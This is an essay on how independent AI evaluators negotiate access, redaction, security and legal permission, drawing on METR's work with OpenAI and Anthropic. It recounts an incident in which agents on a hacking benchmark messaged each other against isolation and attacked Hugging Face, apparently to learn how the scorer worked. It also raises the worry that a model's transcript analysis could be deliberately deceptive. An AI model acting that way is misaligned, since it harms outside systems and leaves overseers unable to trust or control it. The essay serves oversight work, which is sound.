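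The American plan drew almost 300 comments, and the United States went back to renegotiate. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the members agreed in December 2017 to exempt technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The bureau's rule, which took effect in March 2022 according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, created a licence exception for exports to most destinations. The exception does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without authorization from the system's owner, operator or administrator.

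That is a good starting point for AI evaluators, because testing a model's hacking skill can require the same exploits and software as a real attack. The evaluator should ask what the client will keep when the work ends, and whose systems the client could use it against. "Reason to know" is a better standard than actual knowledge because the evaluator gains nothing by avoiding awkward questions. If the client wants an agent that breaks into systems without their owners' consent, the evaluator should decline. Some security companies accept lawful government work of this kind, but they should not present it as evaluation.

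The right response is less clear when a developer asks for the attack software from a finished test to rerun the test on its next model. The purpose is reasonable, since the developer needs some way to track progress. The evaluator could rerun the test itself, or supply a version that works only against the simulated targets. If the developer also sells offensive tools, the evaluator should not hand over a general version.

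Sometimes an objectionable client wants defensive work. In April 2017, the spyware maker FlexiSPY tweeted that it planned to move its bug bounty to HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with security researchers. Hackers had recently breached FlexiSPY, which was offering up to $5,000 for flaws in its systems. SC Magazine reported that HackerOne was receptive at first, although HackerOne's chief executive said FlexiSPY never became a customer.

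HackerOne published the arguments for and against working with the spyware company FlexiSPY. The argument for was that flaws in spyware can expose the people it monitors, including children and victims of domestic abuse, so fixing them might protect those people. The argument against was that fixes would help the company more than its victims, and that a "Secured by HackerOne" label would help it sell more spyware. HackerOne decided to keep its vulnerability disclosure service, through which outsiders can report flaws, open to any organisation that operates legally and deals with hackers in good faith. It refused FlexiSPY a bug bounty and now reserves bounties for organisations that behave ethically.

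FlexiSPY replied that the decision was political and that no competent legal authority had judged it. But a company does not need a court ruling to turn down a client, and HackerOne's distinction is sensible. An AI evaluator that finds a flaw exposing people's data should warn even a spyware maker, but it does not have to accept a contract to improve the spyware or let the company use the evaluator's name in advertising.

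### Letting a limited test pass for a certificate

Apollo refuses work that would result in a misrepresentation of its research or results. To apply such a rule, an evaluator has to find out in advance what the developer plans to say about the test. It can then compare that statement with what the test could establish.

METR's early work illustrates the problem. Its team tested early versions of GPT-4 under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right to tell outsiders what it found, and never had the version that OpenAI released. There was no formal expectation that the results would affect the release. METR said on an early version of its website that it had not yet completed what it considered an authoritative evaluation of any model.

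OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 also described the main limits of the test. Some people still thought METR was acting as an auditor, and METR had to state publicly that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude, describing the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR was right to do these pilots, because evaluators and developers needed to learn how to work together. But the confusion shows that an accurate system card may not stop readers from inferring more from the evaluator's name than its test can support.

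The same difficulty remained in 2025, when Sato, a METR researcher, commented on METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that the report was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". An evaluator should put a statement like that, in plainer words, near the top of its report, because few people who see the evaluator's name in a developer's announcement will read the comments.

Suppose a developer offers an evaluator three days with a fully safeguarded model and wants to announce that an independent organisation has certified the model as safe. The evaluator should refuse, because it could not support that statement even if every test went well. It should also refuse if the developer will not say how it plans to describe the work.

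An evaluator can accept a rushed test as a search for problems, provided that the developer does not present a lack of findings as evidence of safety. A week may be long enough to find a dangerous ability in a model, but it is rarely long enough to rule one out. Before starting, the two sides could agree to publish a sentence such as "The evaluator tested the model for five days, could not fine-tune it, and may have missed dangerous abilities." If the developer will not publish that sentence because it is too damaging, the evaluator should decline the work.

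### Accepting access that the evaluator cannot protect

An evaluator with access to unreleased models is an attractive target for thieves. In August 2026, METR described the four categories it sorts its data into. The table adds a reasonable minimum set of safeguards an evaluator should have before handling each category.

| METR's category | What it includes | What an evaluator should have first |
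|---|---|---|
| Published | Results and transcripts that anyone can read | A check for sensitive material before publication |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results from public models, and keys to those models | Work kept on the organisation's own systems, spending alerts, and a quick way to cancel keys |
| Sensitive model access | Results from private models, hidden chain of thought, and keys to private or reduced-safeguard models | Access only for staff on the evaluation, separate storage, and someone who can cut off access at any hour |
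| Highly sensitive information | Model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents | Access for named people only, staff training in confidentiality, or reading only on the developer's premises |

METR also has six confidentiality levels that govern who may know or discuss something, ranging from public to internally siloed. In February 2026, METR explained that an unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and that only researchers on that evaluation can use the model or see its output. New staff practise answering awkward questions in live mock interviews. METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses, and has its security tested and audited at least once a year.

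These precautions did not prevent the theft of METR's access key the following month. A researcher with no access to sensitive material had been running AI agents on a personal cloud server, and a flaw in an AI-written app exposed the server to the internet. METR was slow to notice the theft because its evaluations normally use huge amounts of computing and produce many strange errors. It had also set no spending limit on the key, because the credits were free.

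METR's internal barriers limited the damage, because the stolen key worked only for public models. If the key had given access to a model with reduced safeguards, the thieves could have spent three weeks asking for help with tasks the public version refuses. An evaluator therefore needs to be able to detect misuse within hours, and a good written policy is no substitute. METR already held SOC 2 Type I certification, a common security credential, when the key was stolen.

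METR's second incident did less damage but is more worrying. In May 2026, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers probed its public systems and tried to trick its staff. During the same period, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made unpublished data accessible, and the viewer's database mistakenly included some sensitive model data. METR took the vulnerable service offline during its first response, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher eventually found the bug, and METR paid a bounty.

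METR found no evidence that the attackers discovered the bug or read any non-public data. It has since separated its public systems from its internal ones, hired a security lead and set up monitoring for unusual use of its keys. But an information barrier works only if people put the data on the correct side, and METR failed to do this despite having more money and experience than most evaluators.

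Before accepting a model with reduced safeguards, an evaluator should be able to name everyone who could use it and should recently have paid outsiders to attack the evaluator's own systems. The evaluator must also be able to contain the model during tests. If it can't meet these conditions, it should ask for a less sensitive version or decline.

An evaluator should almost always refuse a copy of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Nobody can revoke stolen weights the way a developer can revoke a stolen access key. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* reported in 2024 that experts thought determined states could steal weights even from the developers, and a small evaluator is unlikely to protect them better.

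A skilled ten-person team with no security staff is a borderline case. It could test a reduced-safeguard model on the developer's computers, using a key that works only there and expires when the test ends. The developer might then see the team's questions and train later models to do well on them. That risk is acceptable when testing whether a model could help someone misuse biology, because theft of the model would be much worse than exposure of the questions. If the aim is to find out whether the developer is hiding something, the team needs systems that the developer cannot watch, and it should decline the work until it can secure them.

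## Contract terms on access, redaction and publication

An evaluator has to agree with the developer on what it will see and what it may publish. It can accept most limits on access, because it can disclose them and claim less. Limits on publication are more dangerous, because they can keep readers from learning about the limits on access. An evaluator with little bargaining power should therefore use it to secure the right to publish its conclusions, describe its contract terms and point out what the developer removed.

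### Weak and strong clauses

| Clause | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The developer chooses them and can narrow them later | The evaluator proposes them, and its report lists any that the developer refused |
| Dates covered | The developer picks the period, and the evaluator ignores everything outside it | The evaluator can follow evidence outside the period, or at least mention what lies there |
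| Time | A few days, with no way to extend them | Enough days for the questions, and a right to return if the data turn out to be incomplete |
| Models | The public version only | Every model that the questions concern, with raw chain of thought |
| Data | A sample that the developer selects by an unexplained method | Everything relevant, or a sample that the evaluator draws, with a way to check for gaps |
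| Staff | Written questions to one contact | Private conversations with any employee who is willing |
| Redaction | The developer can remove anything non-public | The developer can remove only what falls on a short list agreed in advance, and gives a reason each time |
| Veto | The report needs the developer's approval | The evaluator decides whether to publish |
| Delay | The review lasts until the developer finishes it | The review lasts a fixed number of days, and silence counts as consent |
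| Describing the terms | The contract is itself confidential | The evaluator can publish the terms in full |
| Pointing out redactions | The evaluator may not mention them | The evaluator can describe what kind of evidence is missing, how much it mattered and whether removing it was justified |

An evaluator has to read these clauses together, because a developer that has given up its veto can still block a report by never finishing its review, or empty it by redacting all non-public information.

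The contract for METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gave METR little protection, but OpenAI cooperated. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post, with an informal understanding that they would check for confidential information and not interfere with conclusions about risk. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. Still, OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

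An informal understanding that the developer will check a report only for secrets is least reliable when the evaluator finds something serious, because that brings in more senior people who may not know about the understanding. The contract should therefore state this limit, and a developer that intends to keep to it loses nothing by agreeing. The contract should also name who does the checking. Lawyers and engineers can recognise a trade secret, but a communications department exists to protect the company's reputation, so it should have no power over an evaluator's report.

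METR had a better arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR wrote a private report for each company. According to METR's posts, which appear in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which non-public evidence went into the public report but had no editorial control. Private reports also preserve what the evaluator wrote before anyone removed anything, so the evaluator can later tell readers how much is missing.

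METR opened the public report with a "redaction summary statement", assuring readers that no company had removed anything important to the conclusions, except where the text noted a removal. METR has included similar statements in its later risk assessments. This practice is useful because regular readers would notice the statement was missing if a developer refused to allow it.

An evaluator can also negotiate the right to comment on redactions in the developer's own documents. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted text and commented on Anthropic's redactions to the public version. METR published two versions of its review, one for each of two versions of Anthropic's report, with an appendix on how the reviews differed.

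### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. About 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked.

On July 28, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents, covering the questions that outsiders should answer, the access they might need and how they should share their findings. METR and Redwood Research reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked under contract to METR. They agreed to answer seven questions:

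1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the agents' key actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of the benchmark contribute to their behaviour?

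The first six closely resemble questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The seventh was a fair question, because ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into by the intended route, and METR found that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. But its answer was also the most likely to help OpenAI, since a flawed benchmark takes some of the blame off the model.

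The agreement left out three topics that METR had proposed: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and could correct it. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The excluded topics were the most relevant to whether such an incident could happen again.

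OpenAI also chose the dates, from June 26 to July 13. It told the investigators that it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to an internal system that day, and July 13 because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. The investigators could support the end date from their own data but had no mandate to check the start date. The period excluded two related events that OpenAI had meanwhile described at Black Hat, a security conference. Agents in training had turned to unauthorised message boards as early as May, and agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The investigators handled this well by naming both events in their report and stating that they had not examined them.

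The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices. After a first draft, OpenAI invited the investigators back for two days in early August to clear up how it had compiled the data. They noted in a second draft that the data were still incomplete, and OpenAI then invited them back for two more days and gave them a fuller set.

Fuller data on the third visit helped the investigators estimate their coverage and correct mistakes. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196, picked with a simple search for agents that used the main message board. The investigators then tried to trace 100 random messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity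 on the board. They had also thought that "PHASEONE", a recurring term in the messages, was a stage of a group project, and learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

A draft that lists its own gaps can therefore help an evaluator get more access, because the developer must either supply the data or let the public read about the gap. This worked here because OpenAI was willing. The original plan covered only two days, and a less cooperative company could have stopped there. A contract should give the evaluator the right to return if a check like the message test shows that something is missing.

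Even six days was short compared with the three weeks METR spent testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents, or the three weeks staff from METR and Redwood later spent on OpenAI's. The Hugging Face attackers operated at a scale where many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process), so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. OpenAI helped by raising the investigators' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

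The agents that did this reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught errors in its work and worried that its analysis was too charitable to the agents in the transcripts. They could not rule out that its reports were deliberately deceptive. A stronger contract would let the evaluator check such analysis with another company's model. OpenAI would understandably refuse to send its transcripts to a competitor, but the evaluator could run an open-weight model on OpenAI's computers.

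The investigators could not query the unreleased research model whose copies made up about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI stated that it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented outsiders from testing how the model behaved when its task was possible or its instructions were clearer. The investigators also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's systems, though they could ask for more data and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

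OpenAI agreed from the start that the public report could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest in curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

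Paraphrasing is a loss in a report about motives, because a reader might draw a different conclusion from the exact words. But the investigators marked the paraphrases, agreed with OpenAI on language to describe the other removals, and stated at the top that OpenAI had otherwise removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is an improvement on METR's evaluation of GPT-5 a year earlier, for which a list of METR's redactions appeared in an online comment by Sato. It covered details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Such a list belongs in the report itself.

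### Whether the investigation was independent

The investigators admitted that wanting to keep developers' cooperation had affected their drafting and redaction. They also disclosed changes that went beyond protecting secrets. According to METR, OpenAI's feedback had led to corrections and to edits of "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone".

Some of those edits probably made the report better. But a developer can change a reader's impression by shifting emphasis without changing any facts, and a redaction summary statement does not cover such changes. To address this, the evaluator could publish the developer's comments with its own replies, or an appendix of changes like the one in METR's review of the sabotage report. If the developer knew its comments would be published, it would probably limit them to errors and secrets.

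Three weeks after the report came out, Gyges argued that METR was not independent of Anthropic. The argument applies at least as well to the OpenAI investigation. OpenAI decided whether to invite anyone, set the dates, supplied the data, and could have dismissed the investigators at any point. Gyges went further and wrote that presenting METR as a meaningful check was suspicious enough to look like an attempt to evade oversight.

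In a post later that September that amounts to a reply, Cotra argued that evaluators should aim for "evidence transparency", which means publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Outside scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they would not have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions. Cotra thought the Hugging Face report "got pretty far" by this standard, although the investigators had not published their prompts or code. A careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as Cotra could.

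The report does contain findings that a company would not want to advertise. Of 533 agents that were on the message board before the attack and still active during it, more than 90% quickly joined in. The investigators searched all their transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human, found between three and six, and saw none that tried. METR has also criticised Anthropic despite depending on it for access. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's case on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and that a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk.

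These examples show that evaluators without legal authority can publish unwelcome findings, but not how many findings an evaluator softened or left out. The investigators' own account suggests that the pressure to do so was real. The Hugging Face report is good evidence of what the agents did during one week in July. The agreement excluded the question of how well OpenAI responded, so the report is no evidence that it responded well, and OpenAI should not cite it as such.

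### Anthropic's October terms and METR's November assessment

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced much stronger terms. Six METR researchers would get company laptops, office space and internal tools, with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic would encourage its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The clauses on publication were the most important part. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reported from the announcement that Anthropic gave up any veto and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted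 content.

Three weeks later, METR published its heavily redacted assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The assessment ran under different terms from those Anthropic had promised, so the redactions don't show that Anthropic broke its promise or that the promise was worthless. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, starting two months before the announcement. METR wrote that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from this assessment, the same broad right that OpenAI had in August.

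METR's other recent work on Anthropic did not use the October terms either. Its review of the section on automated research was part of the same project and came with the same redaction right. Its review of the misalignment section, published on October 20, had the weakest terms of the three publications. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, and that METR expected different terms in future. None of them shows how well the October terms work.

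Anthropic had the most power over the October 20 review, yet it redacted nothing. The reviewers had seen only one internal document, so they had little confidential information to reveal. For the November assessment, METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. The number of redactions is a poor guide to an evaluator's independence because an evaluator that learns more will usually have more confidential information to withhold. A report without redactions may mean that the developer showed the evaluator very little.

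Whether the October terms would have prevented the November redactions depends on the categories of information they allow the developer to redact. Anthropic explained that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. In a study of how fast a company's research is moving, most of the best evidence fits that description. If the agreed categories include anything a competitor could use, the October terms would allow nearly the same redactions. If they cover only things like customer data and model architectures, much more of the evidence should remain unredacted. An evaluator should therefore ask for the full list before signing and check each piece of evidence it expects to rely on against it. If most of that evidence falls within the categories, getting the developer to call them narrow gives the evaluator very little protection.

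In November, METR still had two useful rights, which it traced to a statement on its approach to risk assessment published on October 14. It could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR used these rights to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. These rights are a minimum, because they let readers know that most of the evidence is missing but do not keep it in the report.

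Readers could still check part of the reasoning. Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, with 1.3 or 3 times also plausible. On Anthropic's version of a public capabilities index, scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, and METR offered two explanations for the gap. These details let readers see how uncertain the estimate is. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it. Readers therefore had to rely most on METR's judgment where the evidence was hardest to interpret, which Cotra's evidence transparency is supposed to prevent.

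On November 27, the chair of the UK House of Commons committee on business and technology wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White refused to give the committee either the unredacted report or the missing information, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

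A contract could make that trade-off less severe by naming a second reader, who may read the full report in confidence and then state publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The UK AI Security Institute would be a natural choice for Anthropic, since it already tests the company's models. A second reader would not satisfy people who distrust the whole arrangement, but METR would no longer be the only outsider who had seen the evidence.

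### OpenAI's November terms and the problem of delay

The terms OpenAI announced in November 2026 for its four embedded assessors fall between its August agreement and Anthropic's October terms. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay.

"Confidential" is a looser limit than a list of categories, because a company largely decides what to keep confidential. An assessor should ask OpenAI to list the categories of information it considers confidential, and should settle whether conclusions can ever be among them. A developer could argue that a conclusion such as "we think this monitoring system would miss serious misbehaviour" is non-public information simply because the public did not already know it. The contract should state that the developer can remove facts but never the evaluator's opinion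 of them.

If a contract lets the developer only "request" a delay, an assessor that can refuse keeps control over when it publishes. Without the right to refuse, a delay with no end date amounts to a veto. Even a short delay can make a report useless if the developer is about to release the model it covers.

Recent experience suggests that developers do not need long to review a report before publication. METR published the Hugging Face report ten days after the investigators' last visit to OpenAI, and its assessment of Anthropic a week after the work there ended. Both developers had enough time to review a long and sensitive document, so a 30-day limit would be generous for a single company. If an unfixed security flaw is the reason for the delay, the evaluator can withhold the passage about it and publish the rest.

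Access also varies between the four assessors, since each has its own scope, but all of them, like METR's team at Anthropic, are called "embedded". Each assessor should publish its own terms at the start, as Transluce did, so that readers do not assume it had the same access as another.

### When to walk away

Refusing bad terms can leave the public without an independent account. If METR and Redwood had turned down OpenAI's dates and its broad redaction right, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's own accounts of an attack by one company's agents on the other. Terms can also improve as the two sides learn to work together. OpenAI extended the time from two days to six, and Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reviews for the embedded team. METR similarly supported, in the case of GPT-5.6 Sol, trying out the mechanics of outside evaluation before adding the friction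 of formal oversight.

Accepting bad terms has drawbacks too. The developer can announce that outsiders have investigated, and most people who hear this will never read the part of the report that explains what the outsiders could not examine. The next evaluator will also find it harder to ask for better terms.

The best test of a limit is whether the evaluator can make up for it by narrowing its claims. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, could not claim that the agents never tried to hide from humans, but they could report that they had found only rare and weak signs of it in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and that their search might have missed stronger ones. Readers of that statement can judge how strong the evidence is. By this test, short visits, a missing model, awkward dates and even broad redactions are tolerable, as long as the evaluator can describe them.

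No wording can make up for a term that the evaluator has to keep secret, or for a report that never appears. Five clauses should therefore end the negotiation if the developer will not drop them:

- **A veto over the report or any of its conclusions.** The public would see only the reports that the developer liked.
- **A delay with no final date.** The developer could use it as a veto without having to admit that it had one.
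- **Control over wording.** The developer may correct errors and remove agreed secrets, but the evaluator has to be free to reject every other edit.
- **Secrecy about the terms.** Readers cannot allow for limits that they do not know about.
- **A ban on pointing out important redactions.** A report with hidden gaps is more misleading than no report, because readers will assume that they have seen the main evidence.

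By this standard, METR should not accept the terms of its October 20 review or its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation again. Accepting them was reasonable while evaluators and developers were still working out how to cooperate, and METR disclosed them prominently. But Anthropic has now shown that a leading developer can do without a veto, so the others have less excuse for keeping one. An evaluator can still give private advice on any terms it likes, as long as the developer does not publicly cite it as an outside assessment.

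Developers have good reason to fear leaks, so evaluators can offer tight control over who sees confidential information in return for narrower redaction rights. METR (2026), for instance, shares even the name of an unreleased model's developer only with the researchers working on that model. A developer that trusts the evaluator to keep its secrets has less need for a broad right to redact other information.

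The contract should also let the evaluator withdraw its name after work has begun and announce that it has done so. Redactions allowed under a clause that looked harmless at signing might remove the only evidence for the main finding, or leave a report that reassures readers when the full version would have alarmed them. The evaluator should not sign a confidentiality agreement that covers the negotiation itself, because a developer has little reason to improve its terms if every evaluator that rejects them has to keep quiet about it.

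## Legal permission to test: who can give it and what it covers

A contract with a developer gives an evaluator permission to test only what the developer controls. Testing a computer system without permission from someone entitled to give it may be a crime. Someone who breaks a developer's terms of service may lose their account or be sued even if they have committed no crime.

### American law on computer access and copyright

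The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). According to *Supreme Court Narrows Reach of Federal Computer-Fraud Law*, the CFAA prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. It has no general exception for research, and companies can also sue under it.

Courts disagreed for years about whether people who were allowed to use a computer violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by using it for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court answered much of that question in June 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, was entitled to use a police database only for police work, but he ran a licence-plate search in it for money. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not violated the Act. Barrett (2021), writing for the majority, reasoned that people exceed their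 authorized access only when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders. Lawfare describes this as a test of whether a gate is up or down. EFF welcomed the ruling because the lower court's reading would have let companies turn their terms of use into criminal law.

After *Van Buren*, a customer who types a prompt that the usage policy forbids is probably not committing a federal crime, because customers are allowed to send prompts. But *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, in the ABA Journal, notes that the Court did not decide whether a limit on access has to be a technical barrier or can be a written rule. It is also unclear how the ruling applies to a prompt that gets past a safety filter. Such a prompt looks like opening an off-limits folder if it makes the model reveal another customer's files, but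 much less so if it only makes the model give a forbidden answer.

The Justice Department reduced the legal risk for researchers in 2022, when it announced that "good-faith security research should not be charged". It defined such research as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to promote security or safety. The policy does not stop a state from prosecuting or a company from suing, and a later administration can withdraw it. It also covers only security flaws. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council argued that the law needs to explicitly protect tests for other problems, such as bias and harmful outputs.

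Copyright law creates a separate risk because Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. One exemption covers good-faith security research on a lawfully acquired device, or on a system whose owner or operator has authorized the research.

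In the 2024 round, researchers asked for another exemption, for testing whether AI systems are trustworthy. They wanted to study biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing outputs, and argued that section 1201 stopped them from getting around safeguards such as account authentication. Opponents objected that the proposed wording could cover even Blu-ray players and that the request was premature. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, supported an exemption. It thought section 1201 did not apply to most of the research, but that certain prompts might count as bypassing a control. It also believed the academics who reported that the law discouraged them from doing such research.

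The Librarian of Congress refused the proposed copyright exemption for AI security research. The Register of Copyrights found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, according to the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024). An exemption would not help, since a company could still close a researcher's account. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office as saying that the proposed research "simply is not within the scope of 1201". The Librarian urged Congress to consider the issue.

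The refusal is only a partial setback for researchers, because both agencies doubted that section 1201 covers most of this work. But their opinions do not bind a court in a private lawsuit. Researchers can request an exemption again in the next round, since the current exemptions last until 2027.

### British law and the planned reform

The main British statute, the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, makes it an offence to make a computer do anything with the intention of gaining access to a program or data, if the person knows the access is unauthorized. The prosecution does not have to prove any damage, and the maximum sentence is two years. The maximum is ten years if someone does an unauthorized act intending to impair a computer, or is reckless about whether it will, and life imprisonment for the worst cases involving human welfare or national security. The Act can also apply to an evaluator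 abroad, such as in California, who breaks into a computer in the UK.

The Act has no defence for research. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised one, and the government put the reform in its legislative programme in May 2026. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported, citing people briefed on the plans, that the defence would cover only scanning internet-connected systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, so they could not confirm it was real. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify, and about 300 people hold it. The CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for reform, had called the announcement "a genuine turning point", according to The Record.

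Researchers would also have to carry out the tests personally. The government has not explained how that condition would apply to AI agents, so the new defence might not cover evaluators who use agents. The bill is due in 2027, according to *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026), so there is still time to change it.

### The arrests at an Iowa courthouse

In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired the security company Coalfire to test its defences. Two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, tried to get into the branch's buildings. The branch had authorized the work in writing, and the rules of engagement allowed physical attacks, including lockpicking, as long as the testers did no significant damage, according to Goodin (2026), *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*.

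The testers gave their own account in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026). They had permission for physical tests at five sites, and the client specifically asked them to try covert entry after hours. At one site, a state trooper came across them, checked their authorization and let them continue. The next morning, their contact at the courts found their business card on his desk and emailed to congratulate them.

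In September 2019, shortly after midnight, the testers DeMercurio and Wynn entered the Dallas County Courthouse. They found a door unlocked, closed it, and then got past it to document its weaknesses. The alarm went off, and they waited for someone to respond. Six officers from two agencies verified who they were and told them they were free to go. The officers had not known about the test. The testers' lawyer, Diaz (2026), says in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* that the courts had wanted to keep it from law enforcement so that the results would be valid.

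Then the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived and had both men arrested. Leonard argued that the courthouse belonged to the county, so the state could not authorize anyone to break into it. The testers spent about 20 hours in jail and got out on $100,000 bail. They faced felony charges of burglary and possession of burglary tools, with a possible sentence of seven years. They accuse the sheriff of not telling the magistrate that the state had hired them. They say the magistrate later attested that she would probably have released them if she had known.

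The testers' client, the Judicial Branch, did little to help them. It confirmed that it had hired Coalfire to look for weaknesses in its electronic records, but said it "did not intend, or anticipate" forced entry into a building, according to SC Magazine's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers*. That statement is hard to reconcile with rules that permitted lockpicking. Perhaps the officials who agreed to the rules had not considered that testers might enter a courthouse at midnight.

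Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespassing in October 2019. They dropped the case in January 2020, before a trial expected that April, according to Business Record's *Dallas County drops charges against pentesting employees testing courthouse security*. The testers sued the county and the sheriff for wrongful arrest and defamation, and signed a $600,000 settlement on January 21, 2026. Diaz complained that they could not hold the Judicial Branch accountable in court because the legislature had given it immunity.

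The county's settlement with DeMercurio and Wynn does not decide whether state courts can authorize a break-in at a county building, so future testers in Iowa can't rely on it. The two men believe it confirms that their work was authorized. It does help their reputations, and a county confident in its arrests would probably not have paid so much.

### A client can authorize only what it controls

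Diaz called the case a "turf war" between the sheriff and the state courts. Whichever side was right, the testers would have been much safer with permission from both the county and the state. A client can authorize tests only of what it controls, so when two bodies share control, the tester should ask both for permission.

Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act, access is unauthorized if the person is not entitled to control "access of the kind in question" and has no consent from anyone who is. The kind of access matters because control is often partial. A company that rents space on a server can let testers into its own files, but it has no right to let them into another customer's.

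Asking more people for permission could spoil a covert test, because somebody might warn the guards. To reduce that risk, the tester can tell only one senior person at each body and ask that person to keep quiet. In Iowa, that person would have been the sheriff or someone with authority over the courthouse.

A test of an AI agent can involve more parties than a test of a building, because an agent with internet access can reach systems that nobody thought about when signing the contract.

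| What the agent might touch | Who can give permission |
|---|---|
| The model, through the developer's own interface | The developer |
| The developer's internal network | The developer, along with any outside company that runs part of it |
| Rented cloud servers | The customer for its own account, within the host's rules on testing, and the host for everything else |
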